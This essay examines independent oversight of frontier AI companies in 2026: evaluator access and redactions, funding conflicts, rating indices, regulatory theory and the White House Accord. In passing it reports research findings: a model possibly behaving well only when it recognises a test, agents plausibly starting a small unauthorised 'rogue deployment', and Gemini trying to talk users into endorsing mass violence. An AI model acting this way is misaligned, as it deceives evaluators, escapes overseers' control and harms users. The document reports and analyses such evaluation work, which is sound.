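FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports these events and also announces a $500,000 grant for FAR.AI's evaluations, so Founders Pledge has an interest in presenting FAR.AI's work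 as effective. Still, the timing and the size of the drop make it likely that FAR.AI caused the change.

Evaluators also check companies' reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but thought several supporting claims were weak, partly because the model might behave well when it recognises a test. Anthropic sent a revised report within three weeks.

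METR was harsher about another report, in which Anthropic argued that the same model posed very little risk by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that the sample was too small to show much and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what others had learned since the model went on sale. Reviews like these can correct a company's argument, but they can do little about a launch if they come after it.

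### More access, with conditions

Evaluators gained much more access during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR, along with the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas a few months earlier METR had needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish an evaluation of one coding model.

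The new terms still protected the companies. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, up until it approved the use of its private information. METR also says that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". A reader's comment under the post seems right: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers still don't know what it left out.

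In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks in its offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that their access is comparable to an Anthropic employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

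An example from the next month shows how much redactions can matter. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was worded less confidently, and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR then used internal records and interviews to make its own estimate. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

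METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable worry, especially in a report about speeding up AI research, and METR was free to say where a redaction mattered to its findings. Even so, the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic chose to withhold. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, but it falls some way short of letting the public check the evidence.

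Companies also have to consider whether an evaluator can keep their secrets. METR's *Updates* mention two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although METR believes the attackers did not access anything sensitive.

Even an evaluator with full access to a company's offices and files would face the problems Cotra (2026) describes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

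### Rating

Raters put pressure on companies through embarrassment and competition. They need less cooperation from companies than evaluators do, because they can grade a company on what it has published. But their ratings have little effect unless the company, its customers or the press care about them.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected public documents, sent the companies a questionnaire and gave the evidence to a panel of outside experts, who graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D. Alibaba, also Chinese, got the lowest grade, a D-minus. No company got above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that is smarter than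 people.

The Institute also campaigns. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. An organisation that thinks companies should not be building a technology is unlikely to design a test that gives those companies an A. The outside panel reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the Institute chooses the panel and the questions.

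The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has a narrower scope. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including information about their training data, computing power and users. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the average was 40. A company can score well by being open about a dangerous product, so IBM's models are not necessarily the safest.

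The average score on this index rose from 37 in the first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, in May 2024. The researchers had asked companies to submit reports, and each company released new information on about 17 indicators on average. The companies made these disclosures in reply to the index, so it clearly caused them. The average fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators.

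### Going to the attorneys general

A group with no legal power can ask an official to use theirs. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. American law requires a charity's assets to serve its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce that. Campaigners therefore had to persuade these two elected officials, which was probably easier than persuading OpenAI's investors.

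Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been writing to California's attorney general since early 2024. A coalition of dozens of California charities and foundations joined in. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

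The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on the terms described earlier for share ownership, directors and halting releases. The attorneys general also secured a rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. The attorneys general are entitled to advance notice of major changes in governance.

The campaigners can't claim the whole result, because the officials who obtained these terms were already looking into the deal, and Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time. But OpenAI's own mention of civic leaders is unusually good evidence that the campaign mattered. Many campaigners had also asked for a nonprofit truly independent of the company, but the two boards still shared nearly all their members when the deal closed.

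Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI laws, supported the effort by filing a brief that backed Musk's request for a court order to block the conversion. The judge refused the order in March 2025, so the brief had no visible effect.

### Writing the law

Encode can claim much more credit for California's SB 53, which it sponsored with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by helping to develop the proposal and working with a legislator to get it passed. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53. A sponsor needs a willing legislator, then enough votes and the governor's signature.

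Before SB 53, Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice. Wiener based much of SB 53 on the panel's report, which favoured transparency, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The bill might not have existed without its sponsors. But the panel shaped its contents, and the loss of its audit requirement shows how little control sponsors have once a bill is moving through the legislature. The many groups that only signed letters in favour supported the law but probably did not cause it.

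### A few large donors

Critics of these groups often start with their funding. A large share of it comes from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving between April 2025 and October 2026 for Epoch's research on AI trends. MATS's *Financial Transparency* shows about $15.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 for MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. A donor this large can influence groups without giving them orders, because they can see what gets funded and plan accordingly.

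METR has spread its funding risk more widely. It names the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that calls METR and similar groups "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development, which could still be true after that fundraising, given how much the companies spend.

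*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Coefficient Giving's money reaches METR anyway, through the research organisation RAND. The records support part of this. RAND and METR worked together on Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces a later entry for a $10 million grant from Open Philanthropy to RAND for RAND's work on Canary. So Coefficient Giving funded RAND's side of the project, but the entry does not show any of that money going to METR. Gyges says that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. He also suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND had a tacit understanding that the money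 would end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it.

Partisan critics make much larger claims. In *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a group that supports President Trump's agenda, describes a network of donors and Anthropic insiders that funds left-of-center causes. By the group's own figures, the network has spent $5.9 billion, and the other $37.8 billion is pledges. The spending includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, which also funds work such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. $43 billion is therefore a very poor estimate of the money behind AI safety groups.

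One serious point in the report is that Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, could give some of it to groups that watch Anthropic. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. That rule might not cover a founder who has left the company, and other groups may have no such rule.

### Close to Anthropic

Gyges objects mainly to METR's social connections. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with such connections would often have to withdraw from an audit. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic.

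METR also accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models, though it takes no cash from AI companies. Tokens on this scale are worth a lot of money, and METR would struggle to do its research without them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among its requirements for an evaluator. Free tokens, company equipment and a desk in the company's office are hard to reconcile with that requirement.

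Some safeguards exist. METR publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts that it can't remove. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, although this does not cover the donors' investments. METR's published work is also some evidence against capture, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to report publicly that Anthropic miscounted its own survey. METR has never claimed to be a regulator, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

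Still, friendship is more likely to affect small decisions than main findings. An evaluator might let a redaction pass or give a colleague's explanation the benefit of the doubt without readers knowing. METR described roughly this in its admission about preserving relationships. Gyges goes too far when he says that METR was never meaningfully independent, but he is right that an accounting firm would face stricter rules.

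People also move between companies and independent groups. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who now promotes outside audits. Cotra came to METR from Open Philanthropy. The usual defence is that very few people know how to test a frontier model, and most of them learned at a company or a group like METR. That is a good reason to hire them, but it doesn't remove the worry that an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic will go easy on Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory waiting periods for moves in both directions, which would help but would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

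### Nobody elected them

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls safety groups "unelected intermediaries" and compares them with the people who policed speech on social media. The organisation campaigns against what it regards as online censorship. Some of the paper's evidence is weak. It notes that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the US government, but RAND's government contracts are not METR's income. It also objects to the political opinions of METR's chief executive, which have little bearing on whether an AI agent can evade monitoring.

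Critics are still right that nobody voted for METR, Encode or the Future of Life Institute. Campaigners have a fairly strong reply, which is that they have to work through officials who do face voters. California's legislature could have rejected SB 53, and the two attorneys general could have ignored the coalition. Citizens are also entitled to petition their government, even when a rich donor funds the petition.

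The reply is weaker for embedded evaluators. Anthropic and METR made their arrangement privately, and no legislature decided who should examine Anthropic or what they should look for. If a law ever gives groups like METR an official role, it will need to specify who appoints them and who can remove them.

Donors can also try to influence public opinion. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for polling and publicity to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. This is ordinary advocacy, and Founders Pledge was open about it. But anyone who reads that the British public supports those institutions should know if the poll was paid for by a donor trying to defend them.

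Donors' priorities also help determine which risks get attention. METR mainly studies whether people could lose control of AI, and Founders Pledge made its grants from a fund for global catastrophic risks. A small organisation has to specialise, and others, including consumer groups and the AI Now Institute, work on harms such as job losses and bad medical advice from chatbots. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover addiction and self-harm as well as weapons and hacking. But foundations face nothing comparable to an election, which can correct a government's neglect of a problem.

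### Campaigns with hidden origins

Humans First presents itself as a movement of grassroots conservatives who want careful regulation of AI. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that it grew out of a project set up by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and that its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. It began as a cross-party effort but became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter, within about a month of a public meeting in New York in March 2026. Some of Trump's allies suspect it is "astroturf", a campaign that wealthy interests disguise as a popular movement.

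Kremer says that Humans First had separated from the Center before she joined and has taken no money from Moskovitz, whom she doesn't know. More than 60 figures loyal to Trump signed the group's letter asking him to examine and approve powerful models before release, presumably because they agreed with it. The reporting shows where Humans First came from, but not that its original backers still direct it. Publishing a list of past and present donors would resolve most of the suspicion, and any group that demands openness from AI companies should be willing to do so.

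### What each owes the public

American law imposes different duties on a charity like METR and a company like Anthropic, and neither answers to the public as an elected government does.

| | Donor-funded charity | Shareholder-owned company |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purpose | A charitable one | Profit for shareholders, balanced at Anthropic and OpenAI against a stated public benefit |
| Who chooses its leaders | Usually its own board | Shareholders, except where a trust or foundation elects directors |
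| Who can enforce the purpose | Mainly the state attorney general | Mainly shareholders |
| What it must publish | Yearly finances and top salaries, but usually not donors' names | Audited accounts and major risks, if its shares trade publicly |
| Who can hurt it in practice | Donors, and companies that withdraw access | Customers, investors, staff and regulators |

A charity formally has a stronger duty to the public than a company does, because it has no owners and may not be run for private gain. But few people check whether it fulfills that duty. An attorney general who supervises thousands of charities is unlikely to ask whether an evaluator fought hard enough over a redaction. More people can penalize a company, but most of them want good products or good returns and care about safety only when it affects those.

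Companies and independent groups also differ in how much damage they can do. A bad evaluation can mislead the public or unfairly harm a company's reputation, while a bad decision at a frontier company can let an agent into a national health system. Bovens's test of accountability, which is who can demand an explanation and impose consequences, therefore matters more for the companies. Groups that publish judgements on them should still disclose their donors, contracts and conflicts of interest. If METR misses a fault and somebody gets hurt, the victim may be able to sue the company, but would probably have no claim against METR because it promised them nothing.

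## Why might oversight fall to the companies if watchdogs weaken?

Independent groups could lose their influence over AI companies in fairly ordinary ways. Donors might move on, companies might withdraw access, or lawmakers might stop listening. Oversight could then pass to the companies without anybody having chosen that. The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use or sell. Silence also settles the matter, because a company that hears no objection will go ahead.
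2. The company can always decide. It has the model, the records and the staff.
3. Anyone else needs information about the model, the skill to interpret it, and standing, which means a recognised position from which to object, such as a regulator's powers, a right to sue or a contract.
4. When outsiders lose any of these, the company's decision stands.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, made versions of this argument throughout 2026. In *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, criticised a White House plan for AI law. "Power does not regulate itself," they wrote, and without enforceable rules "accountability is voluntary". In September, Wheeler stressed the need to make AI companies decide in the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*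 (2026). After six companies signed the Accord, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it left them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The think tank Brookings, which published these articles, receives donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, though Wheeler's argument is not one they would welcome.

Wheeler and Baer blame the gap on government and want an expert federal agency. Their article on the White House plan does not discuss nonprofits. A well-staffed agency with real powers could restrain the companies even if METR and Encode closed. Weaker watchdogs therefore lead to company control only if government depends on them for something.

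Oversight would probably fall to the companies because one watchdog rarely has the information, skill and authority to act. METR has a good deal of information and skill but cannot stop a launch. A state attorney general can go to court, but may have nobody on staff who can interpret a model's training records. Losing an evaluator could therefore leave an official unable to oversee the companies, even with every legal power intact. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, warns of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with enough tokens, and access to the chips that run AI models, can do the research needed to hold the companies accountable.

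However, companies usually have the final say already, even while the watchdogs are fairly strong. METR improved OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI never asked it whether to release the model. The watchdogs' role is better described as making it more likely that somebody discovers a bad decision and that the company faces consequences for it. If they weaken, the company still decides, but it has less reason to fear those consequences.

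### Why a few companies outweigh a large public

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The rule would be worth having, because the public would gain $1 billion and the companies would lose $500 million. But each company would readily spend a few million dollars fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to support it for the sake of $10.

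People would also benefit from the rule whether or not they had campaigned for it, so each has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Cameron and Gordon (2021) describe the same problem with political information in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. A citizen who studies what politicians are doing helps all the citizens who don't, so too few people study it.

Donors can pay a nonprofit to give AI companies the attention that individuals won't. This is a point in favour of the large donors whose influence critics dislike. But if the donors leave, the public that benefits from the group can't easily replace it.

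Wansley (2019) calls business associations the most important of the concentrated, wealthy groups that repeatedly deal with government, but notes that some scholars think their influence is greatly exaggerated.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because they can use it to raise their profits. Texas Politics' *Capture Theory and Monopoly Control* summarises the resulting idea of "capture", in which an agency works for the leading company or association in the industry it is supposed to control.

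AI companies' requests for federal rules fit Stigler's account of regulation. In June 2026, the day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security, OpenAI published a full framework for regulating frontier AI. The framework would copy several state laws, including California's SB 53, into federal law, then stop states from making their own. It would also strengthen CAISI, the government's testing unit. Washington was still searching for an approach at the time, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

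When officials have no plan, a company that gives them a complete one has a good chance of setting the standard. The plan may still be a good one. A stronger CAISI could burden OpenAI, though it might burden a small rival more. A critic would need evidence about particular decisions to show that companies have captured AI policy.

### Fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave an influential answer to the worry that legislators have little reason to pay attention when voters don't. It distinguishes two ways for Congress to check on government agencies. Congress can send out "police patrols", actively looking for trouble, or rely on "fire alarms", giving outsiders ways to complain and waiting until somebody does.

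As Cameron and Gordon explain, relying on others to raise alarms takes Congress much less effort because they do the monitoring. An agency may also behave well because it expects an alarm if it doesn't. A legislature that appears to be ignoring an agency may therefore have it under reasonable control.

Independent groups bring complaints about AI companies to legislators who worry about them. If the groups weaken, legislators will receive fewer complaints, and a busy politician could easily take that as good news. To check, the legislature would have to start monitoring the companies itself, which takes staff who understand frontier models.

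Oversight that relies on complaints also depends on their quality. Cameron and Gordon compare biased complainers to students, who tell the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the mark is too high. An AI safety group is likewise more likely to report a missing safeguard than an unnecessary one, and people who complain too often may be ignored.

Alarms also work best when the audience can check the evidence with almost no effort, since otherwise the accused can dismiss it as fake. Cameron and Gordon make this point about election candidates, but it applies well to AI. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki could point to the site's edit history. But outsiders can't easily check METR's redacted report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so an alarm from METR works only as long as people trust METR.

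### A third party at the table

Complaining from outside is a fairly weak role. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, wanted independent groups to become full participants in regulation, an arrangement they called "tripartism". They start with an example by John Scholz, in which a regulator wants a firm to remove sulphur from its smoke. These are the results for one year:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every rule |
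|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, at a cost to the firm of $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades the rules | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading the rules, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other side does. If both follow these incentives, the regulator removes 75 tons and the firm pays $3 million, which is worse for each than cooperating. But if they expect to deal with each other for years, they can do better by having the regulator stay flexible while the firm cooperates and become strict when it cheats.

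Long and friendly relationships also help a firm to win over its regulator. A regulator captured in this way stays flexible even when the firm cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a study of 96 Australian agencies, which were less inclined to prosecute when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many of them from that industry. Their reluctance could reflect healthy cooperation or capture. Frontier AI is similar, with a handful of companies and a small pool of experts who mostly know each other.

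Ayres and Braithwaite don't think all such influence is harmful. A regulator who cares a little about a firm's costs won't make it install an expensive filter if it has found a cleverer way to cut pollution. Reiss (2012) similarly argues that close relations can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that scholars should investigate when they do instead of calling such relations capture.

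To prevent harmful regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give an independent group three rights: to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations with the firm, and to sue or prosecute as the regulator can. A firm that wanted to cheat would then have to win over both the regulator and the group.

Suppose it costs $20 million in lobbying to win over any one organisation, and cheating is worth $100 million to a firm. If the firm had to win over only a regulator, it would gain $80 million. If it also had to win over five independent groups, it would spend $120 million, so it wouldn't try. If even one group refused, the money spent on the others would be wasted, and Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that any company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Each time a group closes, capturing the regulator becomes cheaper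 because the firm has one fewer organisation to win over.

Groups can be captured as well, by a firm, a political party or a leader who wants a career in politics. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this, because members can replace a bad leader or set up a rival group. Competition is much less reassuring for AI, because a rival to METR would need rare experts, a lot of computing power and the companies' permission, while an environmental group can start with some volunteers and a lawyer.

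Other groups may be too confrontational, because conflict brings in members and donations. Ayres and Braithwaite think that shutting groups out makes this worse. A group that cannot see the records cannot tell whether the firm is cooperating, so it has reason to favor strictness, which removes more sulphur in the table whether or not the firm cooperates. Companies that complain about unreasonable campaigners might therefore find them more reasonable if they shared more information.

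Ayres and Braithwaite admit that their case is purely theoretical. They also report a finding by Scholz that seems to count against it: workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where workers were more involved. They reply that he measured involvement by counting complaints, and bad enforcement may well cause complaints. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that giving such groups more power is unlikely to serve the general welfare.

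Both sides would probably agree that today's AI evaluators, who depend on the companies for access, are far from tripartism. Ayres and Braithwaite say their scheme won't work where the weaker party has neither a power base nor information.

### When cheating starts to pay

Larkfield, the invented company with the model L5, can gain $100 million by skipping a safeguard and launching early. If anyone finds out, it will lose $1 billion to fines, damages and lost business. It keeps the $100 million in either case. Regulators have a 4% chance of discovering what it did, employees a 3% chance of exposing it, and independent groups a 6% chance of detecting it.

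The chance that they all fail is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.94, or about 0.875, which leaves about a 12.5% chance that at least one detects the cheating. On average, cheating costs Larkfield $125 million in penalties and gains it $100 million, so it loses $25 million.

Without the groups, the chance that everyone fails to detect the cheating rises to 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.931. The chance of detection falls to 6.9% and the average penalty to $69 million, which makes cheating profitable.

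With these chances of detection, losing the groups changes whether cheating is profitable only when the penalty is between about $800 million and $1.45 billion, as Larkfield's $1 billion is. Regulators and employees could deter cheating by themselves if the penalty were $2 billion, while at $500 million cheating would be profitable even with the groups watching. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so nearly all of Larkfield's $1 billion would have to come from lawsuits and lost customers, which depend heavily on somebody telling the public.

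Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the failure of one channel doesn't make the others more or less likely to fail. In practice, the three channels affect each other. Employees may be less willing to speak up if there is no group they trust, but regulators may work harder once they can't rely on anyone else.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Average penalty | Average result of cheating |
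|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators, employees and groups | 12.5% | $125 million | Loses $25 million |
| No groups | 6.9% | $69 million | Gains $31 million |
| No groups, and the employees' chance drops to 1% | 5.0% | $50 million | Gains $50 million |
| No groups, and the regulators' chance doubles to 8% | 10.8% | $108 million | Loses $8 million |

The channels may also overlap, with everyone noticing the same careless cheating and missing the same careful cheating. If the groups caught every case that regulators or employees would have caught, the total chance of detection would be 6%, and Larkfield would cheat whether or not the groups existed. Nobody knows the real percentages for any AI company, so the example can show how losing a watchdog might matter, but not how much.

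### Newspapers and rivers

The best evidence on lost watchdogs comes from American local newspapers. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) found that after a local paper closed, violations at nearby facilities of publicly listed companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, where Peter works, this happened within three years. The violations included breaches of environmental, workplace safety and consumer protection rules. The researchers found that local economic conditions, the local level of fraud and the firms' own circumstances did not explain the increase.

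The 1.1% rise in violations is small, but the larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious. Heese's explanation, reproduced by Talking Biz News, is that a company can pay the penalty and keep its reputation if the local media don't make a fuss. The true increase may be larger, because the study could count only violations that came to light, and fewer probably do in a town without a newspaper.

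Regulators evidently kept catching companies' violations after the papers closed. Oversight in these towns weakened, but it did not fall to the companies. The research itself depended on a watchdog, since its data came from Violation Tracker, a database compiled by the nonprofit Good Jobs First.

In *Do Nonprofits Encourage Environmental Compliance?*, Grant and Grooms (2017) matched yearly records of inspections, pollution violations and enforcement under the Clean Water Act with the locations of nearby groups that look after rivers. An early version of the work, in Grooms's dissertation, *Three Essays On Enforcement and Compliance with Water Regulation*, found fewer of the most serious violations where there were more groups. Official enforcement and penalties did not change, so the groups seem to have influenced the firms directly.

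Simply comparing places with and without groups could mislead, because people may form groups where the water is dirty. Grant and Grooms therefore used land cover to predict where groups would exist. This method works only if land cover doesn't affect firms' compliance in some other way, which is hard to be sure of.

The early version also found that state governments inspected less as the number of groups increased. Officials may have thought the groups were already watching the firms. If so, they might inspect more when the groups leave, making up for some of the loss. But an agency that has cut its inspectors can't rebuild quickly, and firms might face weaker oversight for several years while it does.

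Both studies involve industries that outsiders can observe. A river group can take a water sample downstream from a factory without permission, and a reporter can talk to workers at the gate. Most of the evidence about a frontier model is on the company's own computers. AI groups may therefore achieve less than river groups, and they can lose their influence more easily because a company can take away their access. The newspapers and river groups also had the backing of laws with fairly clear limits.

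Much of the binding regulation on American AI companies comes from states such as California and Illinois. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and the press follow them less closely. If AI watchdog groups lost their funding, few others might check whether a state agency enforced its AI law.

### Who else might step in

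Several other institutions could take over from independent groups, and most have more power than any nonprofit. But it is unclear whether they could use that power without independent experts to tell them what is going on inside a model.

| Possible substitute | What it could do | Need for independent expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Force a company to hand over records and pay damages | High, for expert witnesses |
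| Insurers | Charge more, or refuse to cover a model | High, until there are enough past accidents to price the risk |
| Investors | Replace directors or withhold money | High, unless they accept the company's own account |
| The press | Publicise a problem | Moderate: low for a leaked memo, high for a technical flaw |
| Foreign regulators | Fine a company or ban a product in their own markets | Moderate, since they can hire their own experts |
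| Security agencies | Press a company to allow tests or delay a launch | Low for hacking, higher for other harms |

Courts may not fill the gap left by weaker watchdogs, because somebody has to bring the cases. Gardner (2025), in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, examined the formal notices that people send before suing polluters under the Clean Water Act, and found that the presence of interest groups influences whether such suits happen. If AI works the same way, weaker groups would mean fewer lawsuits. Courts are also slow. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that after-the-fact antitrust cases can't keep pace with technology markets. A lawsuit over the safety of a model that its maker has already replaced would have the same problem.

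Investors have plenty of influence, but their interests differ from the public's. Without the independent groups, Larkfield's shareholders would be $31 million better off, on average, if the company skipped its safeguard. An insurer would have better incentives because it pays when things go wrong. But it would still need someone to test L5 before setting a price, and would probably hire the same few experts who now work for evaluators.

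Foreign regulators can protect people beyond their borders if a company prefers to sell one version of a model everywhere, but they can do little about a model that a company uses only in its own country for its own research.

The events of 2026 cast serious doubt on the idea that companies would be left to oversee themselves. The Trump administration had publicly championed deregulation, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fear of cyberattacks forced the administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said they wanted outside testing of frontier models before release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government's later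 framework for such models is voluntary only in name.

A large enough accident can also draw attention to a missing safeguard without any watchdog, though only after the harm is done. Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered the July break-in themselves. In an interview with a Google executive for Lawfare, Frazier said that people in Washington were now discussing kill switches and government ownership of AI companies, which would have seemed ludicrous a few months earlier.

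Government scrutiny of this kind doesn't necessarily make anyone accountable to the public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which models its framework covers or what the thresholds are. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the tests used to decide may be classified. According to one of Fortune's sources, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller AI companies worry that such rules could entrench their larger rivals.

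A security agency may well stop a dangerous launch that a company would have allowed. It is less likely to care about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and it has little reason to tell the public what it finds. It deals repeatedly and in secret with a few large companies, with no third party involved. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect companies to capture a regulator under similar conditions.

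## How much of AI oversight do companies control at the end of 2026?

In the United States, frontier companies still mostly oversee themselves. They write their own safety standards, run most of the tests and decide when to launch. Federal officials pressed them harder as 2026 went on, but mainly through voluntary agreements and secret testing. The companies' legal obligations come from a few states, the European Union, and older statutes on deception and consumer harm.

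### The Accord's four layers

President Trump and six companies signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

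Each company promises four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal checking team. These employees confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
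3. An outside auditor or evaluator. This person or firm makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from all the others and make sure that managers act on them.

Large banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but they also have a government supervisor who can read the auditors' findings and order changes. Under the Accord, everyone who checks the company works for it, sits on its board or has a contract with it.

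The Accord includes no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." In the four layers, however, each company polices only itself. Google, for example, gets no right to inspect OpenAI and would probably not want to be inspected by a competitor.

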